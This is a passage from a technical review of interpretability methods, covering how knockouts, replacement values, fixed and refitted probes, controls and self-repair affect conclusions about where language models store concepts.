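Choe and colleagues then zeroed attention or feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token over five consecutive layers, much as Geva and colleagues had done over ten. They measured a version of the attributes rate, which is the share of top-ranked tokens related to the subject, but also counted tokens close in meaning to the listed words. They required a similarity of at least 0.7, so "fight" would match "combat" (0.71), but "cinema" would not match "movie" (0.68). In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the share fell sharply after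 they removed early feed-forward outputs. In the two Qwen-based models, removing early attention outputs also caused a sharp fall.

Severing and zeroing thus seem to give contradictory results in Qwen. Choe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of severing. They argue that information can take other routes through attention when one is closed, whereas a feed-forward sublayer works on each token separately, so severing it interrupts the flow directly. They consider zeroing more reliable for attention and conclude that Qwen stores many facts in its early attention layers.

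Alternative routes may explain part of the result, but they can't explain all of it. Recall fell sharply after zeroing five of Qwen's 28 attention sublayers, even though the other 23 remained at the same position. Intervening on a wider band of layers might close more routes than severing a few selected layers, so the comparison would be clearer if both interventions covered the same layers.

The two methods also test different things. Zeroing starts from a clean run and tests whether the subject's last token needs early attention. Severing starts from a corrupted run with a clean vector already restored at that token, and tests whether the vector needs further attention to have its effect. If early attention in Qwen gathers the parts of a name and feed-forward sublayers then retrieve the facts, zeroing attention should do great damage and severing it should do little. Restoring the early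 attention outputs should help, since they contain the clean information about the other parts of the name. All three predictions match the results, so the results can be explained without assuming that severing failed or that attention stores facts.

The experiments also used different measures. The severing experiment measured the probability of one correct answer, while the zeroing experiment measured how many highly ranked tokens were related to the subject. A model could lose many related tokens and still assign the correct answer a high probability, or the reverse.

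Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration experiment with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens, and early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in GPT models. These subjects had no other tokens to gather, so gathering the parts of a name cannot fully explain the effect. Early attention in Qwen must also do something useful with the token's own vector. Severing attention on these prompts, with the clean vector restored below layer 4, would test this directly, but Choe and colleagues report only restoration for them.

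### Differences within model families

The contrast between GPT and Qwen doesn't hold reliably across whole model families. In GPT-2 Large, restoring early attention outputs had a substantial effect, unlike in the other GPT-2 models. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoration showed no clear role for attention at the subject's last token, but zeroing early attention markedly reduced the share of related words. The larger LLaMA-3.1-8B depended on early feed-forward sublayers instead. Among the DeepSeek models, the LLaMA-based model resembled LLaMA, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-based version needed both early attention and early feed-forward sublayers. The 7-billion-parameter version gave inconsistent results, which Choe and colleagues don't explain.

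Meng and colleagues suggested that models with fewer layers must process the subject's name in one or two attention sublayers, which would make early attention more prominent. The results don't support depth as the only cause, because the 12-layer GPT-2 Small showed no clear attention effect at the subject's last token, while the 48-layer Qwen-2.5-14B showed one.

Choe and colleagues also compared the models' designs:

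| Model | Feed-forward width | Attention heads in total | Vocabulary | Main early component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,200 | 50,257 | Feed-forward |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 512 | 128,256 | Feed-forward |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1,024 | 128,256 | Feed-forward |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 336 | 151,936 | Attention |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 13,824 | 1,920 | 152,064 | Attention |

Neither feed-forward width nor the number of heads separates the two groups. The LLaMA and Qwen models share a memory-saving form of attention that GPT-2 lacks, so it can't explain the difference between LLaMA and Qwen. Vocabulary size does separate the groups in the table, but three model families are too few to distinguish its effect from those of Qwen's other differences, including its training data. Choe and colleagues suspect an interaction between design and training. For a concept probe, a result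 from GPT-2 XL can therefore suggest which layers and components to test in another model, but it can't replace the test.

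## Replacement values, refitted probes and controls

The same knockout in the same model can support opposite conclusions, depending on what the researcher puts in place of the removed output and whether they retrain the probe afterwards. A drop in the readout also means little until we know how far it falls when the researcher removes something else.

### Zero, mean, resampled and optimised values

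Suppose that a sublayer writes the vector a(x) at one position for the prompt x. The main replacements are:

| Replacement | Value used instead of a(x) | What it removes | Effect on later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the sublayer wrote, including what it writes for every prompt | Inputs may be unlike any in training |
| Mean | Average of a(x′) over a reference set of prompts x′ | What varies from prompt to prompt | Inputs usually stay closer to normal |
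| Resampled | a(x′) for one randomly drawn prompt x′ | Any connection with x | The value is normal but may contradict the rest of the stream |
| Optimised | The constant a that minimises the average of D(a, x) | What varies from prompt to prompt | The least disruption that a constant can cause |

D(a, x) measures how much the model's predictions for x change when a replaces a(x). Li and Janson (2024) introduced the optimised value in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

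Averages can leak information about individual prompts. Li and Janson average activations separately at each token position, but pool the later positions, which only some prompts reach. Without pooling, the average at the last position of the longest prompt in a dataset would be that prompt's own activation.

In the film example, attention contributed 2.2 to the probe score of the "hated" prompt and −0.4 to that of the "loved" prompt, and the threshold was 2. If we freeze the feed-forward outputs, the replacements give these scores:

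| Replacement for the attention output | "hated" | "loved" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Zero | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Mean of the two outputs | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Output from the other prompt | 1.0 | 3.6 | −2.6 |

Replacing the component's output with zero or the mean closes the gap between the classes, as any constant would, because a constant adds the same amount to both scores. But the two replacements leave the scores on different sides of the threshold, so a researcher who looked only at negative reviews would conclude that zeroing removed the concept and mean replacement did not. The gap is therefore a safer measure than the scores of one class. Using the other prompt's output reverses the gap, lowering it by 5.2, and half of that drop comes from information the swap added.

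### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is deleted, a well-calibrated classifier gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent. If the component instead carries its value for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 100 per cent. Spoofing can also produce a combination of activations that no training text produced, which may make later layers behave erratically.

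No constant carries information about the prompt, so every constant deletes equally much. If one constant does more damage than the optimised one, the excess must come from spoofing. Li and Janson prove that the same holds for resampled values, because these are also independent of the prompt. They then replaced each of the 156 attention heads and feed-forward sublayers of GPT-2 Small in turn, on prompts where the model has to name the person who receives an object:

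| Replacement | Average change in predictions | Optimised change as a share of this one (median, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7 |
| Optimised | 0.0035 | 100 |

For the median component, spoofing accounted for nearly nine tenths of the measured effect of zeroing. Resampling did almost as much damage as zeroing on average, even though the component really does produce each resampled value. Li and Janson argue that nearly any change to one component takes a network outside its normal range, because the values of different components largely determine one another. Using a typical value therefore doesn't solve the problem if that value conflicts with the rest of the stream.

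The choice of replacement can also change which layers seem important. In causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. They then restored attention outputs at the last token, five layers at a time. Compared with noise, the constant raised peak recovery, at layers 30 to 34, from 20.2 to 42.6 per cent of the lost probability. Average recovery around the middle layers, 15 to 23, fell from 7.0 to 1.7 per cent, so their modest apparent contribution largely disappeared.

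Optimised constants also offer a milder alternative to removing attention from layer k to the end. Li and Janson replaced the attention outputs at the last token of GPT-2 XL with one constant per layer, from layer k onward. When they started at about layer 35 of 48 or later, the model's predictions hardly changed. The predictions at this position therefore depended little on information brought in by attention in roughly the last quarter of the layers, at least on average over the test prompts.

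Replacing a component with an optimised constant has its own bias, because it measures how well the model can perform without the component. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant may activate a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task. In a probe experiment, I would tune the constant using only the model's predictions, so that the probe's readout stays independent of the tuning.

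*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut models down to the components needed for one task, and had to keep more components when it zeroed the rest than when it replaced them with their means. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, zeroed single attention heads in a small transformer that had learned to pick one of 20 answers using a selector in the prompt. Ignoring the selector would give a loss of log 20, about 3.0, but zeroing any one of the four heads in the first layer raised the loss from near zero by 3.3 to 3.7. Some of the excess over 3.0 may be spoofing, though these heads may also have carried other information that the model needed. Sahasrabudhe warns that zeroing gives later layers abnormal inputs and suggests mean replacement as a more faithful test.

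However, the choice between zero and the mean doesn't always matter. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed sets of important attention heads and feed-forward sublayers in five models and measured accuracy on six tasks. Across pairs of tasks, the drops under zero and mean replacement had a correlation of 0.97. This is compatible with Li and Janson's results, because correlation measures only how closely the two sets of drops follow a straight line. It would be just as high if every drop under mean replacement were half as large as under zeroing. Removing many important components at once also has a large effect whatever replaces them, and the replacement value is more likely to change the conclusion when the effect is small.

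### Layer normalisation after a large output disappears

Zeroing a large output also changes how strongly later sublayers read everything that remains. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides each entry of the stream by the root mean square of all the entries:

normalised xᵢ = γᵢ xᵢ / √(ε + mean of x²)

Here γᵢ is a learned weight and ε is a tiny constant. Suppose the removed output is three times as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it. The whole stream is then √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16 times as long as the rest alone. Zeroing the output shrinks the divisor by the same factor, so every remaining term enters the next sublayer 3.16 times as large as before.

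This can redirect attention even if the removed output was unrelated to the concept. An attention score is the product of a vector from the reading position and a vector from the position being read. If the researcher zeroes the output only at the reading position, its scores for earlier positions also grow by a factor of 3.16, provided the model has no further normalisation or bias terms at this step. Two earlier positions whose scores differ by 1 would normally get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Zeroing increases the difference to 3.16 and changes the weights to 0.96 and 0.04.

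Mean replacement largely prevents this if the large output is nearly the same for every prompt. If the outputs point in many different directions, their mean is short and the problem returns. A resampled output normally has a realistic length but introduces more spoofing. A more direct check is to repeat the knockout with the divisor frozen at its value from the intact run. If most of the drop disappears, rescaling was the main cause.

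### Fixed and refitted probes

A fixed probe keeps the direction and threshold it learned on the intact model, so it measures whether the concept is still readable in its original form. To refit the probe, the researcher runs the altered model on the training prompts, trains a new probe on those activations and tests it on other prompts. The refitted probe measures whether the concept is linearly readable in any form. If the fixed probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the information is still present but has moved to another direction.

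That conclusion requires ruling out a simple shift in the scores. Suppose a knockout lowers the scores of both film prompts by 1.7, from 3.6 and 1.0 to 1.9 and −0.7. Both scores are now below the threshold, so accuracy falls to 50 per cent, but the gap between them is still 2.6. Refitting only the threshold, or measuring AUROC, would show that the direction still separates the prompts perfectly.

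*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a fixed probe can be badly misleading. The study removes directions rather than sublayers, but the same problem applies to both. Jiang trained five types of small network, including transformers, on three tasks: checking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, composing permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Each network had four layers and 128-dimensional activations, and Jiang trained each type on each task with four random seeds. In each trained network, Jiang trained a probe for the correct answer at one layer, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and then trained another probe.

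The new probe nearly always did as well as the old one. In the transformer trained on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 before and after. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value. Jiang explains this with a two-entry vector (y, y) that stores the answer y twice. A probe that reads the first entry fails completely when that entry is removed, leaving (0, y), but a new probe can read y from the second entry.

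To remove every linear copy of a concept, Jiang repeatedly trained a probe and deleted its direction until no new probe beat chance or the number of deleted directions reached a limit. Most of the small networks reached the limit, which was 100 of 128 directions. Jiang also fine-tuned Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size on the tasks, and only 4 of 16 runs with these models reached chance within 256 directions. A concept can therefore have far more readable copies than one probe can detect, so a fixed probe's failure is poor evidence that the concept is gone.

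Refitting can mislead in the other direction, because a new probe may detect an early trace of the concept, written below the band, that the original probe did not use. If the new probe succeeds, information about the concept remains, but the removed sublayers may still have contributed to it. Reporting results from both probes is most informative.

Both probes must also read the same vector that the intervention changes. Jiang points out that, for Pythia models, a common software library returns the raw residual stream after every layer except the last, where it returns the stream after final normalisation. A probe trained on that last output would read a different vector from the one changed by a knockout on the raw stream, and the software would not report an error.

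### Fixed and refitted probes in tabular models

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of probe on transformers that work with tables instead of text. These models receive a table in which only some rows have labels, and they predict the labels of the other rows. In TabPFNv2, which has 12 blocks numbered from 0, a probe for the correct label performs poorly until block 8, and its score then jumps from 0.467 to 0.780 at block 9.

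They trained probes on the intact model, zeroed one block and reapplied the probes without retraining. The main text describes the knockout of block 0 as skipping its feed-forward sublayer. For the refitted version, they zeroed each block's feed-forward sublayer and trained new probes. The table also includes TabICLv2, which first uses a separate network to compress each row of its input table into one vector. They removed the last block of that network.

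| Removed component | Fixed probe, before and after | Refitted probe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, block 9 | 0.780 → 0.451 | 0.907 → 0.844 |
| TabPFNv2, block 0 | 0.780 → 0.404 | 0.907 → 0.426 |
| TabICLv2, last compression block | 0.812 → 0.555 | 0.812 → 0.752 |

The fixed probes for TabPFNv2 cover 49 datasets and the refitted ones only 11, so we can compare the sizes of the drops but not the accuracies. For block 9, the fixed probe lost 33 points and the refitted one about 6, so most of the label information was still readable at layer 9, but no longer in the form that the original probe used. TabICLv2 gives the clearest contrast, because refitting recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. The model's own accuracy still fell by 28 points, so its later layers could not use the information well in its new form.

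When block 0 was removed, by contrast, refitting the probe recovered hardly anything. The refitted probe lost 48 points on the 11 datasets. In a comparable test on the larger collection, it lost about 40, no less than the fixed probe's 38. These numbers fit a loss of linearly readable information better than a change of coordinates. Biloš and colleagues nevertheless conclude that block 0 sets up a coordinate system for later blocks, since refitted probes still recover some label information without it. With a fixed probe alone, removing block 0 and removing block 9 would have looked almost equally destructive.

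### Random directions and equal-width bands

Deleting many directions can cripple a model whatever those directions contain. Jiang therefore compared each set of probe directions with a random set of the same size. The drops below are shares of the network's accuracy above chance:

| Network and task | Directions deleted | Drop, probe directions | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, brackets | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
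| Transformer, brackets | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Transformer, permutations | 96 on average | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-160M, odd or even | up to 256 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

For brackets, deleting 100 directions causes a larger drop than deleting 32, but deleting 100 random directions also causes much of that drop. The comparison at 32 directions is therefore more convincing.

Random directions can still be too weak a control if the activations hardly vary along them. Jiang also drew random directions along which the activations vary as much as along the probe's direction, to within 20 per cent. Deleting one of these lowered relative accuracy by at most 0.004 across 32 settings, so variance alone did not explain the damage from deleting the probe's direction. The corresponding control for a sublayer knockout projects the activations onto such directions before and after removal. If the gap between the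 classes shrinks by a similar proportion along all of them, the knockout has disturbed the activations in general.

For layers, the equivalent control is to ablate a band of equal width elsewhere in the model. The refitted probes of Biloš and colleagues provide an example with bands of one block. Zeroing the feed-forward sublayer in any one of blocks 1 to 4 lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, while zeroing it in block 5 or 6 lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and in block 7 by 9. The 6-point drop from block 9 is therefore unremarkable, even though probe accuracy rises most steeply there.

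This control can be impossible with wide bands. A ten-layer band in the middle of GPT-J, at layers 10 to 19, leaves nine layers on either side, so every other ten-layer band overlaps it. Narrower bands allow a fairer comparison but leave more room for self-repair.

### Controls matched for type and damage

Attention heads and feed-forward sublayers differ greatly in size, so a random set of components is a fair control only if it contains as many of each as the set it is compared with. Li and Subramani match their random sets this way. They calculate how much more accuracy the model loses when they remove the components selected as important than when they remove the random set, then divide the difference by the intact model's accuracy. With one of their two selection methods, the result averaged 0.56 over models and tasks, so the selected components clearly mattered more than the random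 ones.

Yet the selected components were not specific to their task. Removing the set chosen for one task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing sets chosen for other tasks. With the second selection method, the difference was 5.4 points. Removing a selected set can thus lower accuracy more than removing a random set because all tasks depend on the selected components. The equivalent check for a concept probe is to apply a probe for an unrelated concept to the same altered activations.

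The type-matched control also seems to fail in Gemma 2 2B. The selected sets contain over 20 of the model's 26 feed-forward sublayers, so too few remain to form a second set with the same composition.

Researchers can also choose control components that match the knockout in general damage instead of in number. The usual measure of general damage is language-modelling loss, the model's average prediction error on ordinary text. A researcher can measure how much the knockout raises this loss, then choose other components whose removal raises it equally. If the probe score falls much further after the knockout than after the control removal, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

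Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, used damage matching to test whether certain attention heads build a concept. Llama-3.1-70B had to complete word sequences that followed abstract patterns such as "AAABAAA", where the next element is B. The researchers found 130 "repetition heads", which attend mostly to repeated elements. These heads tended to represent the abstract pattern and were in similar layers to the heads that represented it best. These correlations could mean that the repetition heads supply the concept.

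They zeroed these heads and measured the concept in 73 later heads. For each head, they compared which prompts produced similar outputs in a multiple-choice format with which did so in an open-ended one. A high correlation means that the head represents the prompts consistently across formats. For the damage-matched control, they drew random sets of heads and adjusted their size until removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by about as much. This took only 25 heads. They also removed 130 "novelty heads", which attend to the odd element out, from similar layers:

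| Heads removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in concept measure |
|---|---|---|
| 130 repetition heads | −5.5 | +0.026 |
| 25 damage-matched random heads, average of five sets | −3.8 | −0.017 |
| 130 novelty heads | −15 | −0.060 |

Removing the repetition heads lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 65.0 per cent, while the concept measure rose slightly from 0.401 to 0.427. These heads therefore contribute to accuracy, but the later heads still represent the pattern without them. The controls make this null result more convincing because they show that the measure can fall.

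The damage was not matched exactly. Removing the random sets lowered the log-probability by 0.090, while removing the repetition heads lowered it by 0.059 but reduced accuracy more. The concept measure did not fall at all when the repetition heads were removed, so this mismatch matters less than it would if the measure had fallen slightly. The experiment also removed only 130 of the model's 5,120 attention heads, so it doesn't show that the concept is independent of attention.

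A fixed classifier for the pattern identified it correctly on every prompt in all three conditions. This agrees with the other measure but adds little, because perfect accuracy could not reflect the weakening seen in the concept measure after the novelty heads were removed.

### Held-out prompts

Choosing components, replacement values or layers on the same prompts used to measure an effect can exaggerate it. Li and Subramani therefore selected components on 1,000 prompts per task and measured the damage on 200 others. In their causal tracing experiment, Li and Janson trained the optimised constants on 60 per cent of the facts and tested them on the rest. For probes that read several positions per prompt, Jiang splits the data by prompt rather than position, because neighbouring positions in one text can be nearly identical.

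Researchers also need to fix the readout layer in advance. In Jiang's bracket task, several layers often tied for the highest probe accuracy, and the random seed determined which one ranked first. In one small Mamba network, deleting the probe's direction reduced the accuracy above chance by 12 to 14 per cent at one tied layer and did not reduce it at the other. Jiang's rule is to take the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best.

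## How to read a drop, a partial drop or no drop

If the probe score drops and the controls don't explain the drop, the removed sublayers may have written the concept or supplied an input that other sublayers needed to write it. Removing them may also have caused general damage that the controls were too weak to reveal. If the score stays the same, the sublayers may be irrelevant, another copy of the concept may exist, or later layers may have rebuilt it. The table assumes that the probe and the knockout are at the same single position, with the knockout in a band of layers below the probe.

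| Removed | Result | Readings still open | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Drop | Attention copied the concept from another position; it copied material that feed-forward sublayers turned into the concept; it wrote the concept from the position's own vector; general damage | Freeze the feed-forward outputs at their intact values. Block attention to other positions only |
| Attention | No drop | The concept was in the stream below the band; feed-forward sublayers wrote it from what the position already held; attention outside the band brought it; later sublayers rebuilt it | Probe at the lower edge of the band. Extend the band up to the probe |
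| Feed-forward | Drop | These sublayers wrote the concept; they converted it into the form the probe reads; they prepared the vector for later attention; general damage | Refit the probe. Freeze the later attention outputs |
| Feed-forward | No drop | Attention copied a finished concept; feed-forward sublayers wrote it at another position; it was in the stream below the band; later sublayers rebuilt it | Repeat the knockout at the source position. Remove both types together |

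The two knockouts are more informative together than separately. If both cause large drops, the most likely explanation is that attention brings in information and a feed-forward sublayer turns it into the concept. If neither does, the concept probably entered the residual stream below the band, or either type of component can supply it alone.

A partial drop is harder to interpret. Suppose the gap between two classes falls from 2.6 to 1.3. The removed sublayers may have supplied half of the gap, or all of it, with later layers rebuilding half. If freezing the later sublayers at their intact values makes the gap disappear, they had been rebuilding it. A partial drop can also come from averaging prompts that lose the concept completely with prompts that lose nothing, so it helps to plot the drop for each prompt.

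### The size of the Hydra effect

The Hydra effect is the best-known case of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues measured it on 1,209 factual prompts by ablating one sublayer at a time at the last token, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They measured compensation as the sum of the resulting changes in every later sublayer's contribution to the predicted token's score.

In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. If a sublayer directly contributes 1.0 to the score, ablating it would lower the score by only about 0.3. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the general explanation for this compensation.

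The source of the compensation changed with the depth of the ablation. After ablations in earlier layers, much of the compensation came from later attention sublayers. At layer 23 of 32, where the lost contribution predicted the compensation best, nearly all of it came from feed-forward sublayers that lowered the token's score less than usual.

The score can also stay unchanged because of cancellation, in which a later sublayer subtracts what attention wrote. The probe score in the intact run helps distinguish cancellation from repair, because a cancelled signal never reaches the readout, while a repaired one is there both before and after the knockout.

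### What causes self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. One cause is the final normalisation, which divides the stream by its size S before the model scores the next token. If ablation changes this size to S′, and nothing else responds,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × intact score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

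If the intact score is 15, the lost contribution is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. This final rescaling doesn't affect a probe on the raw stream.

A few feed-forward neurons also compensated strongly. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer offset a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40 per cent of cases. Both the neurons involved and the amount of repair varied between prompts. For some tokens, removing a head improved the prediction.

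*Every Ablation Is a Dose* challenges the idea that later components switch on to repair damage. The study used four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers weakened the difference between true and false in these neurons step by step, from λ = 1 in the intact model to 0 for no difference and −1 for a reversed one. The contribution of a later unit followed a nearly straight line:

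contribution = own + γλ

A unit with a negative slope γ pushes more toward the verdict, or less against it, as the signal weakens. Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. This pattern fits an account in which the ablation releases an opposing response that was already present. A component that switches on only after a failure should instead stay flat and then rise.

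The evidence covers one main task, and the researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth. A similar test for a concept probe would scale the attention output to 75, 50 and 25 per cent before removing it. If the compensation grows steadily as the output is reduced, it is more likely to be a response that is always active than a backup that starts only when attention is removed.

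### Repair in larger models

The same removed contribution can cause very different drops in models of different sizes. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". They removed the heads that retrieve the name and measured the correct name's score minus the other name's. The drop has an exact breakdown:

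drop = removed contribution − reduced suppression − backup response − normalisation

"Reduced suppression" comes from heads that normally lower the answer's score, and the backup response is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward sublayers. In a second run, Gupta and colleagues froze the heads that responded most at their intact outputs. In a third, they froze the suppressing heads too:

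| Pythia model | Removed contribution | Drop, nothing frozen | Drop, backup heads frozen | Drop, both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In the smallest model, removing the heads slightly improved the answer, although they had contributed 0.797. The frozen runs show that the model had compensated for the removal, mostly through reduced suppression. The unfrozen runs alone could wrongly suggest that only the larger models use these heads. The drop in a frozen run can exceed the removed contribution, because freezing some heads changes what later components do. It is therefore more reliable as evidence that repair occurred than as an exact measure of its size.

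### When a removed direction returns

These studies measure repair in the scores of output tokens. McGrath and colleagues left open whether a similar effect exists for internal features. The closest evidence comes from *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026). Feed-forward neurons in the 32-layer model Phi-2 depend on the reference direction, which is the average activation over a body of text, to stay inactive by default.

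Tuomi deleted this direction from the stream at layer 6 and measured the later stream's cosine similarity with it. The similarity was 0.16 below normal at layers 10 and 14 and 0.10 below at layer 18, and it returned to normal by layers 26 to 30. Tuomi describes this as re-accumulation over about 12 to 16 layers, which matches these results if the count starts at layer 14, before the recovery began. The direction returns because the average output of every layer points partly along it.

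Removing the direction repeatedly did much more damage. Tuomi measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities are unchanged:

| Layers where the direction was removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 6 only | 1.43 |
| 10 only | 0.52 |
| 14 only | 0.27 |
| Every measured layer from 14 on | 0.55 |
| Every measured layer from 6 on | 4.38 |

Removing the direction at every measured layer from layer 6 onward caused a drop about 8.4 times as large as removing it at layer 10 alone. Comparing with removal at layer 6 alone seems fairer, since the repeated removal also starts there, and the drop is then about 3 times as large. In both comparisons, removal at a single layer understates how much the model depends on the direction.

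However, this direction is nearly constant across ordinary text, whereas a concept direction must distinguish between prompts. There is no reason to expect a concept that one sublayer writes once to return in the same way. To check, one can delete the concept's direction at one layer and track the class gap at later layers. If the gap returns, deleting the direction from later attention outputs, and separately from later feed-forward outputs, would show which type of sublayer restores it.

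### Why effects don't add up

Even without repair in later layers, the drop from removing two components can differ from the sum of their separate drops. Suppose that components A and B together add 4 to a probe score. They might each write half, each be able to write all of it, or write it only when both are active:

| Arrangement | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Gain from restoring A alone |
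|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each writes 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Either can write the full 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both are needed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the two single drops. If the joint drop is 4, the interaction is 0 for independent components, +4 for duplicates and −4 when both components are needed. Single knockouts alone would make duplicates look irrelevant, because removing either one causes no drop, and would count the same drop of 4 twice when both components are needed.

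*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured such duplication in GPT-2 Small with prompts like the one about Mary and John. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowered that name's lead over the other only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

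Interactions also depend on the scale of the readout. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, replaced the outputs of pairs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Small with values from another prompt. On a measure of gender bias, the effect of replacing both layers differed from the sum of their separate effects by about −37 to +11.

But this measure is the relative change in a ratio of probabilities, and separate effects on a ratio can multiply. If one intervention triples the ratio and another quadruples it, together they multiply it by 12. The separate changes are then 2 and 3 and the joint change is 11, which leaves an interaction of 6. On a logarithmic scale, the interaction is zero. Some of the interaction that Yan and colleagues measured may therefore come from using a ratio.

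### Wider bands and joint knockouts

If the band of removed sublayers extends to the probe, later sublayers of the same type cannot repair the loss, but those of the other type still can. To find out how the two types interact, the researcher also needs to measure the effect of removing both.

This joint effect requires no extra run for a probe on the raw stream. If both types are missing at one position from layer s through the probe's layer L, nothing is added to the stream, so it stays at x(s−1). The joint drop is therefore

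w · x(L) − w · x(s−1)

and both terms come from the intact run. In the worked example of a sublayer knockout, removing attention lowered the score by 4.0, removing the feed-forward sublayer lowered it by 3.0, and removing both would lower it from 4.5 to 0.5, also a drop of 4.0. The interaction is 4.0 − 7.0 = −3.0. This is the part of the score that the feed-forward sublayer could write only with attention's help. A positive interaction would instead suggest duplication or repair between the two types.

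The search for backups among many components needs a different method. Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads. They ranked the heads by the increase:

backup score = effect after removing the set − effect in the intact model

They prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant component. In the GPT-2 test, their ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. The AUROC fell to 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the ranking was specific to the removed heads. Across 12 tests of four mechanisms, however, its average rank correlation with directly measured repair was only 0.123, so it is less reliable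 where the backups are unknown.

### Regression over random subsets

Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impossible. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced COAR, short for "component attribution via regression", which estimates all the components' effects from random combinations. For one input, the procedure is:

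1. Choose a random subset C′ containing a fixed share of the components.
2. Ablate the subset and record the readout f(C′).
3. Repeat with many other subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the readout from the components that remain.

The model is

f(C′) ≈ b + Σ wⱼ, summed over all components j outside C′

The regression fits b and the coefficients wⱼ by minimising the sum of squared prediction errors. Each wⱼ estimates how much the readout falls when component j is missing, averaged over many combinations of other missing components. For a concept probe in a 32-layer model, the components could be the model's 64 sublayers, and f could be the probe score. The researcher could compare the attention and feed-forward coefficients. The next section describes a study of uncertainty that applies COAR.

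Shah and colleagues tested COAR mainly on image models. In one with 22,720 components, they fitted the coefficients for each image using 100,000 random subsets, each with 5 per cent of the components ablated. Predictions for new subsets had a correlation of 0.65 with the true results, compared with 0.34 for predictions based on single ablations. COAR therefore predicts joint damage much better, but it still leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. They also report predictive results for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

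The coefficients depend on how many components each subset removes. Take the duplicates A and B, either of which can write the full 4, so that removing A matters only when B is also missing. If each is missing with a probability of 10 per cent, A's coefficient is 0.4, and the regression predicts a drop of only 0.8 when both are missing. At 50 per cent, the coefficient is 2 and the regression correctly predicts a drop of 4 for removing both, but it also predicts a drop of 2 for removing A alone, when the true drop is zero. No coefficients can fit both cases, because the formula has no interaction term. A sensible check is to repeat the regression with different subset sizes and to test any important pair directly.

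### Necessity and sufficiency

Knockouts test whether a component is necessary, meaning that the readout fails without it. Restoring a component's clean output in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that this output brings the readout back when the rest of the relevant information is missing. Neither result implies the other. In the example with A and B, each component is sufficient but not necessary if the two are duplicates, and necessary but not sufficient if the readout requires both.

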